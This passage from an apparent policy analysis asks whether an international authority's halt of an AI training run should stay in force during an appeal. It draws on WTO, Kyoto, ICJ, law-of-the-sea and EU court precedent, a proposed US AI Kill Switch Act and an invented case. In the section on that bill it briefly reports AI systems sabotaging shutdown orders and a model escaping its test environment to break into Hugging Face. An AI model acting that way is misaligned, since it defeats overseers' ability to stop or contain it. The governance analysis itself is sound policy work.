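WTO rules on retaliation give the appellant another argument. If a state objects to the amount of retaliation proposed against it, the question goes to arbitration under Article 22.6, and the other state may not retaliate until the arbitrators have finished. A halt is also a coercive step against a state, so the appellant could argue that the halt should not apply until the appeal is decided.

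| WTO act that the halt most resembles | What happens to that act during the challenge | Training during the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| National trade measure | Stays in force | Stopped |
| Panel report | Has no binding force until the appeal ends | Continues |
| Retaliation | Waits for the arbitrators | Continues |

WTO practice is a poor guide to whether a halt should wait for the appeal. A government can generally continue the disputed conduct until a WTO dispute is over, and this favors the appellant, whose developer was training a model. That delay is tolerable in trade because a government that loses can lift a steel ban the next day and stop the damage, whereas a state that loses an appeal after a model is finished cannot reverse the training.

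The WTO's time limit for appeals would be more useful to copy. Under Article 17.5, an appeal should take no more than 60 days and may never take more than 90. The parties can argue only about law, not facts. If an appeal suspended the halt, though, the training run in the invented case would finish shortly before even a 60-day appeal ended. The limit also depends on a working appeals body, and the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

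### The Kyoto Protocol and Croatia's appeal

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, is a closer precedent. Its enforcement branch decides whether one of those countries has broken the rules, and the decision stands while the country appeals.

The appeal rule is in section XI of Decision 27/CMP.1, which the member governments adopted in 2005. A country can appeal only a decision that relates to its emission target, and only on the ground that the branch denied it due process (a fair procedure). It has 45 days to appeal to the governments' yearly meeting. The governments can override the branch by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting, but they must then send the case back to the branch rather than decide it themselves.

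In *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), the secretariat of the UN climate convention saw the limits on which decisions a country can appeal as a way to protect the branch's independence and stop countries from using appeals to obstruct its work. It also warned that a country with a pending appeal would want a quick answer, because the decision binds in the meantime and the governments meet only once a year.

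The Kyoto Protocol's appeal rule is some evidence against the claim that states will accept strong enforcement only if an appeal suspends it. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups, describes the right to appeal the enforcement branch's decisions as a significant concession to China and the G-77, a bloc of developing countries. These countries wanted governments to keep some oversight of the branch, and they accepted an appeal that left its decisions in force. But developing countries had no emission targets under the protocol, so the rule would mostly bind others, whereas the United States and China would be negotiating an AI rule that binds their own companies.

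Croatia brought the first appeal. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to its emissions for the base year, from which the protocol calculated each country's allowance. Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* reports that expert reviewers found the addition broke the accounting rules. In late 2009 the enforcement branch declared Croatia non-compliant. According to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the branch also gave Croatia three months to submit a plan to correct the problem and barred it from the protocol's carbon-trading schemes until it was resolved.

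Croatia's appeal arrived on 14 January 2010 (UNFCCC, *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision*, 2011). Croatia did not submit the plan that was due on 2 March 2010. The branch replied that its decisions stay in force during an appeal, and asked that the governments be told the plan was missing. The governments took up the appeal in Cancún between 29 November and 10 December 2010, but ran out of time and postponed it for a year (UNFCCC, 2012).

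Croatia withdrew the appeal on 4 August 2011, before the next meeting. The secretariat published its paper on how to handle such appeals six weeks later. The governments noted the withdrawal and closed the case in Durban that December. Croatia had dropped its disagreement with the reviewers and asked to rejoin the trading schemes, and the branch readmitted it in early 2012.

The appeal had lasted 567 days without a ruling. A supporter of keeping decisions in force during appeals could say the rule worked, because Croatia gained nothing by waiting and eventually accepted the accounting rules. But a country with a good case might have given up too after 19 months of exclusion. Nobody decided whether the branch had treated Croatia fairly, so the episode doesn't show which explanation is right.

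The case for keeping the halt in force during an appeal depends heavily on the appeal being quick. In the invented case, each idle day costs the developer $20 million, so 567 days would cost $11.3 billion. An appeal confined to due process would also not consider whether the authority's tests were sound. An agreement that keeps the halt in force should therefore let the tribunal examine the tests and require it to rule within weeks.

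The episode also shows that a decision can remain binding without being obeyed. Croatia could not use the trading schemes whether or not it accepted the ruling, but the branch could not make it write a plan. If the chips sit in the appellant's own data centre and only its operator can switch them off, a halt is more like the plan because it depends on the appellant's cooperation. The authority would then have to rely on inspectors and on pressure from other governments. Finke mentions proposals under which states would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop training by withholding one, which would make a halt during an appeal work more like the trading ban.

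### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. This American bill, mentioned earlier for its duty to preserve a model's parameters, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It also has an explicit rule on what happens during a challenge.

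The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime ("such petition does not stay such order"). The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not specify whether going to court would suspend the order. Under general US law, it would not unless the court granted a stay.

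In the hypothetical case, the authority orders the halt on day 40, the developer petitions by day 42, and an answer is due by day 47. If there is no answer, the halt stays in force, and the developer has until day 100 to go to court. American aviation law assigns a similar five-day review to an independent board, but under the bill, the official who issued the order reviews it and can refuse the petition by not answering it. This review is a reasonable way to correct an obvious error, but it does not replace review by a judge.

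The bill regulates systems in operation, not training. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. In a statement on the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that breach began in an internal test, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

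The bill therefore gives only limited support for keeping a training halt in force during an appeal. It is easier to justify keeping a system switched off after it has killed people than stopping a training run over what a model might later do. But a training halt is easier to justify in another respect, because nobody outside the company yet depends on a half-trained model. Shutting down a system in use can disrupt hospitals or power grids that depend on it, and the bill directs the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules.

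The bill's penalties also show that a rule against suspension needs a strong sanction. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which happens to equal the assumed cost of an idle day. In the hypothetical case, a developer that kept training for its last 60 days would owe at most $1.2 billion, while one that obeyed would lose $1.8 billion during the appeal. The bill would also let the Attorney General go to court to enforce the order. An international authority might lack that backing, so its penalties would have to be well above the cost of obeying.

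In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. That could be hard in the Senate, where Rand Paul had blocked a separate "kill switch" bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy in September, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

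### Whether the appellant would withdraw instead

A state that has to keep its developer idle during an appeal may leave the agreement. The other states would then lose their inspectors' access as well as the halt. This threat is serious, but a notice period for withdrawal makes leaving less useful as a way to restart training quickly.

If the state in the invented case gave notice of withdrawal on the day of the halt, Finke's four-month notice period would end around day 160, and the twelve-month period in the draft by Scher and colleagues would end around day 405. The appeal ruling comes on day 130, before either period ends, so a state that expects to win would do better to wait for it. Under the Scher draft, the state would also have lost the use of its large chip clusters by the time it left.

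A four-month notice period is less secure, because a state could file its appeal and its notice on the same day and, if it lost, restart training only 30 days after the decision. Finke based the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, without appeals in mind. It would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. It is also fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

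The appeal therefore needs to be decided well before the notice period ends. Croatia waited 567 days without a ruling, longer than either notice period. With a delay like that, an AI developer could restart training sooner if its state left the agreement than if the state stayed to argue the appeal.

Drafters could also restrict withdrawal during a halt. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing state that is party to an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could likewise keep a withdrawing state bound by any existing halt until the tribunal rules on the appeal. Finke would allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events, and the agreement could specify that a halt is not one of them. A government might refuse to sign on those terms, but it would know them in advance.

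North Korea is a warning, because the notice rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop it from leaving in practice. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed course before the notice took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Finke recounts that it cited American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. No other state has used the treaty's exit clause, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

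A state might also stop complying without withdrawing, which no notice period prevents. Russia did this when it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty, alleging American violations. But a government willing to break the agreement could do so as easily after losing an appeal as during one, so lifting the halt in the meantime would secure its cooperation only until the ruling.

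Automatically suspending the halt during an appeal carries its own risk of withdrawals, because other members might leave if one state's developer kept training while theirs sat idle. The risk would be greatest if that state were the United States or China, whose departure could also end the agreement.

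## The case for deciding each time, and how the International Court of Justice does it

Suppose the issuing authority orders two halts in one week. The first rests on a single borderline test and stops a small run at an isolated site, with 200 days of training left. The second rests on repeated demonstrations of a dangerous ability and stops a frontier run five days before it ends. A judge who decides each time can let the first run resume during the appeal and keep the second halted. If appeals suspended halts automatically, the second developer would finish training before a judge had read the case, and if halts always stayed in force, the first developer would be unable to train for months because of a result that a repeat of the test might have overturned.

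Drafters could not easily get the same result by sorting orders into categories in advance, as the Chicago Convention does. Both orders are halts, and the authority would call both urgent. They differ in the quality of the evidence and the state of the run, and nobody knows either until the day of the halt.

A judge can also choose something between keeping the halt and lifting it, as German courts do. For example, the judge could let training continue for two weeks, or only at a site that inspectors have isolated. If a repeat test on day 60 clears the model, the judge can change the order and the developer could resume training on day 61.

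The judge has to choose before knowing who is right. Collins (2016), in *Provisional Measures*, a report for the Institute of International Law, quotes the English judge Leonard Hoffmann, who said a judge should take the course with "the lower risk of injustice" if it turns out to be wrong. For a halt, that means estimating the appellant's chances and weighing a wrongful halt against a wrongful release. Collins also quotes Christopher Greenwood, a former ICJ judge, who pointed out that courts almost always make such orders at short notice and without examining the evidence in detail.

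The ICJ has long experience of making these decisions between governments. In *The LaGrand effect*, Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026) counted 164 cases between states from 1947 to 2024. At least one side asked for provisional measures, the ICJ's name for interim relief, in 60 of them.

### The five conditions

Article 41 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* lets the judges order temporary measures "to preserve the respective rights of either party" if they think the circumstances require it. That wording gives them wide discretion, but over the years they have limited it by setting five conditions, and a request normally has to meet all of them.

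The court must first have **prima facie jurisdiction**, meaning that a treaty or declaration appears at first sight to give it power over the dispute. In May 2025 the judges refused Sudan's request for lack of it and removed the case from their list. Sudan had accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide, but the Emirates had excluded the court's jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention.

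Next, the applicant needs a **plausible right**. The court explicitly adopted this condition in 2009, and Saengkrai and Yüksel find that the court has since wavered between two versions. In the lenient version, the right only needs a possible basis in law. In the stricter one, which the court has used in most recent cases, the applicant must also offer some evidence that the other side is violating the right.

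The measure must also be **linked** to the right, so that a state cannot use a good claim about one thing to get an order about another. The applicant must face a risk of **irreparable prejudice**, meaning harm that no final judgment could repair. Finally, the matter must be **urgent**, meaning there is a real possibility that this harm will happen before the judgment.

The judges do not always work through the whole list. A Verfassungsblog article (2025) criticises a newer "pick-and-choose" approach, which gives the court flexibility but makes its decisions harder to predict. Writing the conditions into an AI agreement could reduce that problem.

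Meeting the conditions is weak evidence that a state will win its case. In December 2016 the ICJ ordered France to protect a building in Paris that Equatorial Guinea called its embassy. Four years later it ruled that the building had never had embassy status, so France had spent those years under an order protecting a right that Equatorial Guinea did not have.

Applicants seldom get all they ask for. Saengkrai and Yüksel count 252 separate measures that states requested. The court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, refused 135, and made no decision on the other 12.

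### How the orders became binding

For most of the court's history, it was unclear whether states had to obey these orders, until a death penalty case settled the question. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. American authorities had not told them they could contact the German consulate, though a treaty required it. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. On 3 March the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until it had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

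In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), the ICJ's judges held by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached the court's interim order. The American lawyers had relied on the English text of Article 41 of the court's Statute, which says the court may "indicate" measures that "ought" to be taken. The French text, which is equally official, says *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". To reconcile the two, the judges looked to the Statute's purpose, which is to let the court settle disputes by binding decisions. They reasoned that if a party could ignore an interim order, it could destroy the right in dispute before the judgment, so interim orders had to be binding too.

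A state can be held responsible for breaching such an order even if the underlying claim fails. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Saengkrai and Yüksel recount that in its 2024 judgment the court found no convincing evidence that Russia's ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination under the treaty in question, but still held that Russia had broken the order by keeping the ban. If an AI tribunal followed this approach, a state that resumed training against an interim order would be in breach even if the tribunal later overturned the trigger finding.

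Making the orders binding may also have made the judges more careful about granting them. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that in disputes involving neither fighting nor an imminent threat to life, the court was about 30 percentage points more likely to refuse a given measure after LaGrand than before. They do not claim that LaGrand caused the change, and states have also been asking for more measures, from an average of 2.8 per case to 5.9. A state's complaint about lost training time alone would probably fall into this group of disputes, which suggests the court would be sceptical of it.

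### Fallout, pulp mills and Gaza

The ICJ has had to decide several times whether to stop an activity whose dangers were in dispute. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific between 1966 and 1972 and planned more tests. Australia asked the court on 9 May 1973 to stop them. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), 44 days later, the judges voted eight to six to tell France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australian territory.

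France had a serious argument on the facts, because Australia's own radiation advisers had concluded that the fallout did not endanger public health. The judges did not try to settle this and thought it enough that the evidence "does not exclude the possibility" of irreparable damage, a very low standard. France refused to take part in the case, partly because it had excluded disputes about national defence from the court's jurisdiction, and it carried on testing that summer.

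The judges were much less willing to step in when Argentina, fearing pollution, asked them to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on a shared river until judgment. In the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), the court refused by 14 votes to 1, 70 days after the request. According to Opinio Juris' *ICJ Rejects Argentina’s Request for Provisional Measures* (2006), the court saw no evidence that the decision to authorise the mills posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river. Neither mill would start operating for at least another year. The court added that Uruguay was building at its own risk, since the final judgment might go against it. In 2010 the court ruled that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly but had not broken its duties to protect the river, and the one completed mill stayed open.

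An AI developer could cite this precedent to argue that training is like construction, and that the danger begins only when someone uses the model. But letting a party proceed "at your own risk" protects the other side only if the losing party can undo what it has done. Workers can dismantle a mill, and anyone on the opposite bank can see whether they have. Deleting a finished model may not get rid of it, because someone may already have copied its files.

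South Africa's case against Israel shows how quickly the court can act in a war. On 29 December 2023, South Africa alleged genocide in Gaza and asked the judges, among other things, to order Israel to suspend its military operations. The court issued its order 28 days later, on 26 January 2024. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, explains that the court found a plausible right to protection from genocide but made no finding that Israel had violated it. The court told Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide, to let aid in and to preserve evidence, but did not order a ceasefire. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza* looked at 49 earlier cases and found the court less likely to grant requests that included a stop to military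 action.

In May 2024 the court went further and ordered Israel to stop its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The judges then disagreed publicly about whether the order banned the whole offensive or only operations that might destroy the Palestinian population there. A tribunal that partly lifts a training halt could cause the same confusion unless it specifies which chips may run and for how long.

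A more recent order concerned Essequibo, a large region that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. On 6 March 2025 Guyana asked the court to order Venezuela not to hold elections for the territory. The court issued the order 56 days later, on 1 May. Venezuela held the vote anyway on 25 May and elected a governor for the region, though it put the polling stations on its own side of the border.

### Caution under the law of the sea

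The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a rule on interim relief that would in some ways suit an AI agreement better. Under Article 290, a court may order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights, as the ICJ may, but also "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment", so a judge can protect something that belongs to neither party. The article also requires the parties to comply "promptly", which avoids the doubt about binding force that the ICJ had to resolve in LaGrand. If a case is too urgent to wait for the parties to set up a tribunal, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg can order measures in the meantime.

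It did this in the Southern Bluefin Tuna cases of 1999. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had agreed on catch limits for a badly depleted stock, but Japan then began an "experimental" fishing programme on top of its share. Japan argued that the extra fishing would provide better data on whether the stock was recovering, while Australia and New Zealand thought it could damage the stock further. They filed their requests on 30 July, and the tribunal ruled 28 days later.

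The judges admitted that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. They held that the three countries should act with "prudence and caution" in the meantime, and ordered all of them to keep to the last agreed catch limits and count any experimental catch against them. Tuna stocks don't collapse in a few weeks, so it was not obvious why the matter was urgent. Judge Tullio Treves explained in a separate opinion that it was urgent to stop a trend towards collapse, because each step of the decline added to the harm. An AI authority could make the same argument about a training run with 60 days left, without having to show that any particular day would be the dangerous one.

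The precautionary order reduced Japan's catch for 343 days, until an arbitral panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. A developer halted for as long would lose $6.9 billion at the rate in the invented case.

### A state that asks to be released

In nearly all of these cases, the applicant asked the court to restrain another state. France was free to test and Uruguay was free to build unless the judges ordered otherwise. In an appeal against a training halt, however, the restraint already exists, and the appellant asks the judge to remove it.

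This changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the Nuclear Tests case, doubt about the fallout helped Australia, which feared the harm and had asked for the order. If an AI tribunal copied that standard regardless of who was applying, doubt would help the developer. Its state would only have to show that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage from the halt, which almost any appellant could do. The court was cautious in 1973 because of the danger of radiation, not because Australia was the applicant. In a dispute about a halt, the comparable danger comes from continuing to train, so the authority should have to meet only the low standard when showing risk, and the appellant should have to meet a higher one.

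The ICJ has heard a few requests of this kind. In 1992 the United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya asked the court on 3 March to protect it from coercion. On 31 March, three days after the hearings, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The court refused Libya's request on 14 April, 42 days after it was filed, because states' duties under the UN Charter override their other treaties and the Council's order appeared to bind Libya. The judges presumed at that stage that the order was valid. An AI tribunal that presumed the same of halts would leave most of them in force, though the Security Council has a legal status that a new AI authority would lack.

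Iran did better in 2018, when it asked the ICJ to suspend the sanctions that the United States had reimposed after leaving the nuclear deal. After 79 days the court unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and parts needed for safe civil aviation. These were goods on which lives might depend. The other sanctions stayed in place, and the court left Iran's wider commercial losses for later. By that reasoning, a judge might let a halted company use its chips to serve hospitals but not to train models.

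### The test in the invented case

Suppose the agreement gives an AI tribunal the ICJ's five conditions, and the appellant asks for a suspension order on day 40.

Jurisdiction should be easy to establish if the agreement contains an appeal clause. An appellant could hardly deny the tribunal's jurisdiction, as France did when it was the respondent, while asking the tribunal for help. The appellant could still argue that the authority had no power over a military training run, since that would be one of the questions in the appeal.

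The appealing state would claim a right to train below the threshold. Under the lenient version of plausibility, it only has to cite the clause that allows such training. Under the stricter version, it needs evidence that the authority's tests were unsound, perhaps a second set of results from the same checkpoint. The stricter version makes more sense here, because every appellant would pass the lenient one. The link between the right and the requested measure is clear, since lifting the halt would restore that right.

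The request would probably fail on irreparable prejudice. The developer loses $20 million a day, but that money can be repaid, and the checkpoint survives. A good lawyer would therefore focus less on the financial loss than on rivals that are still training, because a lost lead is harder to restore. If the authority has halted the rivals as well, this argument mostly disappears.

Urgency is easy to show because the loss grows every day. So the judge would probably keep the halt in force, unless the tests looked weak and competitors were pulling ahead.

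All five conditions, however, concern the applicant's rights and harm to the applicant. When Australia was the applicant, the test therefore covered the danger from fallout. In an appeal against a training halt, the danger to the public would weigh against the applicant, and none of the five conditions covers it. A judge could consider it under the general discretion in Article 41, but drafters would do better to copy Article 290 and let the tribunal consider serious harm to people outside the case. EU and US courts weigh the public interest separately.

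How quickly a tribunal decides matters as much as the test it applies. The table shows what would happen if an AI tribunal took as long as these courts did to decide on a suspension order, and then lifted the halt.

| Case | Days from request to order | Developer's loss after the same wait | Training left when the appeal ends on day 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | 1 | $20 million | None; complete since day 101 |
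| South Africa v. Israel; Southern Bluefin Tuna | 28 | $560 million | None; complete since day 128 |
| Nuclear Tests | 44 | $880 million | 14 days |
| Guyana v. Venezuela | 56 | $1.12 billion | 26 days |
| Pulp Mills | 70 | $1.4 billion | 40 days |

A decision that takes 28 days helps neither side much. The developer has lost more than half a billion dollars, and the run still finishes two days before the ruling. A slower decision costs the developer more, but the tribunal can then still stop the run when it rules. Deciding within a day or two, as in LaGrand, would save the developer nearly all of the money, but the judge would have almost no information on which to base the decision. The United States complained in that case that the rush had made the procedure unfair, and the complaint was reasonable, since the court issued the order without a hearing.

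A tribunal could avoid some of these problems by deciding in two steps. Within two or three days, a single judge could lift any halt that was plainly mistaken, such as one based on tests of the wrong model. A full panel would hear the harder requests within about two weeks and, if it lifted the halt, schedule the appeal for before training could finish.

### Who could bring the case

The ICJ could not hear an appeal by the developer against the authority that issued the halt, because Article 34 of its Statute allows only states to be parties and the authority would be an international organisation. Instead, a state would have to bring the case against another state that supported the halt. Russia's appeal over flight MH17, for example, is against Australia and the Netherlands rather than the aviation council whose decision it contests. In an AI case, the United States might have to defend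 a halt against a challenge from China, or the reverse, and the body that ran the tests would not be a party.

UN bodies can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises them. These opinions do not normally bind anyone, but another treaty can make them binding, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025, *The World Court’s Enforcement Dilemma*). This would not help much with a halt, because Article 41 protects the rights of "either party" and an advisory case has no parties.

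The law of the sea is a better model here too. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the Hamburg tribunal, can hear disputes between the International Seabed Authority and a mining company, and Article 290 lets it order provisional measures. An AI agreement could set up a similar chamber where the developer and the authority argue directly about the tests.

### Whether states obey

States have a reasonably good record of obeying the ICJ's final judgments and a poor one of obeying its interim orders, known as provisional measures. Garay and colleagues bring together the main studies. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book found only four cases in which a state had openly and wilfully disregarded a final judgment. Colter Paulson put the rate of full compliance at 80 percent for decisions between 1946 and 1987 and 60 percent from then until 2004. On provisional measures, Schulte called the record "far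 from satisfactory". Matei Alexianu's 2023 survey found compliance of around 50 percent, with a decline in recent years as the court took on more high-stakes cases. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives the same rough figure for orders since LaGrand, though that figure may come from Alexianu's survey.

These percentages depend on how the researcher counts. Schulte was looking for open defiance and Paulson for full compliance, so a state that obeyed half of a judgment would pass Schulte's test and fail Paulson's. Compliance with provisional measures is even harder to classify, because one order often contains several measures. Venezuela held its election but kept the polling stations out of the disputed territory, which one scholar might call a breach and another partial compliance. A state may also do what the court ordered for reasons unrelated to the order.

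LaGrand, the 2001 judgment that held provisional measures to be binding, does not seem to have improved compliance much. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists disregarded orders from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993, when states could still say that the orders did not bind them. Garay and colleagues conclude that the respondents also largely ignored the recent orders against Myanmar, Russia and Israel.

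The court cannot force states to comply with its judgments. The UN Security Council has the power to enforce them but has never used it, and any of its five permanent members can veto an attempt. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could block enforcement against its own AI industry.

Disobeyed orders can still have some effect. Alexianu points out that critics can use them to press a government and its allies, and that Israel's attorney general warned against calls to harm civilians just before the hearings in the Gaza case. Since February 2026, the ICJ's rules have required it to publish states' reports on their compliance, unless a party objects and the court agrees to keep them private. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026), an article on the Open Legal Blog Archive, suggests that this publicity may encourage compliance. But such pressure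 works over months or years, and the developer in the invented case needs only 60 days.

The compliance rate of around 50 percent comes largely from bitter disputes, several of them wars, so it is at best a rough guide to how states would treat a training halt. Data centres are easier to monitor than armies, but a government that thinks its lead in AI is at stake may be no more willing to obey than one at war.

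The record is a strong reason not to make the halt itself depend on a court order. If the authority had to ask a judge to stop the run, training would continue while the judge considered the request. If the wait were as long as in the Pulp Mills case, the run would end ten days before the order came. Even a quick order would need the cooperation of a state that had not yet stopped the training.

If the halt applies from the start and inspectors have already confirmed that the chips are off, nobody has to do anything new when a judge refuses to suspend it. The state can still defy the halt, but it has to restart the chips in front of the inspectors. A conditional release is riskier because the authority again depends on the appellant to stop, for example after two weeks of training on an isolated site. The judge should therefore allow one only where inspectors can cut off the run themselves.

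## How EU and US courts decide whether to suspend a regulator's order

Companies ask European and American courts to suspend regulators' orders far more often than states ask the ICJ for provisional measures. European and American judges seldom suspend an order when the regulator can point to a danger to health or security.

### The European test

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, suing an EU institution does not suspend the disputed act, but the court may suspend it if it thinks the circumstances require that. Article 279 lets the court order any other interim measure it considers necessary.

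EU judges normally will not suspend a refusal, since the applicant would still have no permission afterwards. If an AI authority halted a training run and later refused a request to restart it, suspending the refusal would leave the run halted. The tribunal would need a power like the one in Article 279 to let training resume.

A company that challenges the European Commission sues in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, and asks for suspension in a separate document. The court's president normally decides that request alone. The company must meet three conditions to get a suspension.

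A company asking a court to suspend an order must first show a prima facie case, which means that at least one of its arguments raises a serious dispute with no obvious answer. It does not have to show that it will probably win.

The company must then show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Losing money is usually not enough, because the company can sue the EU for damages later. The president makes an exception if the loss could put the company out of business or permanently change its position in the market.

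Finally, the president balances the interests by comparing the harm to the company if the act stays in force with the harm to everyone else if it is suspended. Unlike the ICJ's five conditions, this one would let a judge consider the danger an AI model poses to people outside the case.

The president has no fixed deadline. In an extreme case he can suspend an act within days, before the other side has replied, and later issue a fuller order, which often takes months. Either side then has two months to appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the higher court, where the vice-president decides. The order applies during the appeal.

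The same default governs appeals against the General Court's final judgments. Naômé (2018), in *The Effects of Appeals*, notes a single exception, for regulations, which are EU laws of general application. If the General Court annuls a regulation, the annulment takes effect only once the time for an appeal has run out or an appeal has failed. If an AI agreement had a similar exception, a general rule halting a whole class of training runs would bind every developer until the second court had ruled, even if the authority lost in the first.

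### Antibiotics, Windows, TikTok and Amazon

In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Its own scientific committee had reviewed evidence from Denmark and seen no immediate risk to public health.

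Pfizer sued in January 1999 and asked for suspension. The president refused on 30 June, the last day of the transition period. He accepted that Pfizer had raised serious questions and did not try to settle the science, but he found that Pfizer had not shown that its losses would be irreparable. In any event, he gave public health precedence over commercial interests. The president of the Court of Justice rejected Pfizer's appeal that November, and Pfizer lost the main case in 2002.

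This is the European precedent most favourable to an AI authority. The ban stayed in force although the regulator's own experts doubted the danger, and no judge had to predict whether resistance would spread. An AI tribunal that followed it would keep a halt in force based on a serious but disputed test. It would probably do the same if the authority's own scientists disagreed about the test.

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position. It also ordered the company to give rivals the technical details they needed to make their server software work with Windows, and to offer a version of Windows without its media player. On 25 June Microsoft asked for these orders to be suspended, arguing, among other things, that its secrets could not become secret again once competitors had them.

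On 22 December, 180 days later, the president refused to suspend the order. Microsoft had a prima facie case but had not proved that disclosure would cause it serious and irreparable damage. It was not enough that disclosure could not be undone; the company also had to show what it would lose. In 2007 the General Court upheld the main parts of the Commission's decision.

The Commission chose not to enforce the two duties while the president considered the request, so Microsoft got almost six months of suspension just by applying for it. If an AI authority did the same, the developer in the invented case would finish its run before the judge ruled. An agreement should therefore specify whether the authority may delay enforcement while a request is pending.

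ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also argued that complying would reveal secrets, in its case how TikTok builds profiles of its users. The Commission had named it a "gatekeeper" in September 2023 under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, and ByteDance sued in November. On 9 February 2024 the president found that the company had not shown a real risk of disclosure, or that disclosure would cause irreparable harm. ByteDance lost the main case that July, eight months after suing, even though the court had used its fast-track procedure.

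Amazon had more success at first. In April 2023 the Commission designated its online store a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content and advertising. This required Amazon to offer shoppers recommendations not based on profiling and to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. On 6 July Amazon asked for both requirements to be suspended, and on 27 September the president suspended only the archive requirement. Amazon had argued that publishing the archive would expose confidential information about advertisers' campaigns, and no later judgment could make that information confidential again.

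The Commission appealed. On 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the Commission had not had a fair chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then decided the request himself. He found that Amazon had a prima facie case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but that a suspension could delay the law's aims for years. He concluded that those aims outweighed Amazon's financial interests, especially since the archive did not threaten its survival. Amazon lost the main case in the General Court in November 2025.

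| Applicant | Wait for the first decision | What happened to the act during the case | Main case in the General Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | More than 5 months | Stayed in force | Lost, 2002 |
| Microsoft | 180 days | Commission held off, then the duties applied | Mostly lost, 2007 |
| ByteDance | Less than 3 months | Stayed in force | Lost, 2024 |
| Amazon | 83 days | One duty suspended for 6 months, then restored | Lost, 2025 |

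All four companies lost in the end, so keeping these acts in force did not produce the equivalent of a wrongful halt. But four well-known cases are weak evidence of how often that kind of error occurs.

The delays are more worrying. If the developer waited as long as Amazon did, the decision on suspension would come on day 123 of the invented case, a week before the appeal ruling. If the halt were suspended, the developer would complete its last 60 days of training on day 183. A successful appeal against the suspension would come around day 305 if it took six months, as it did in Amazon's case. Reversing Amazon's suspension was still useful because Amazon could then start publishing its archive, but a tribunal cannot restore a halt on a training run that has finished.

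### Challenging a measure under the EU's AI Act

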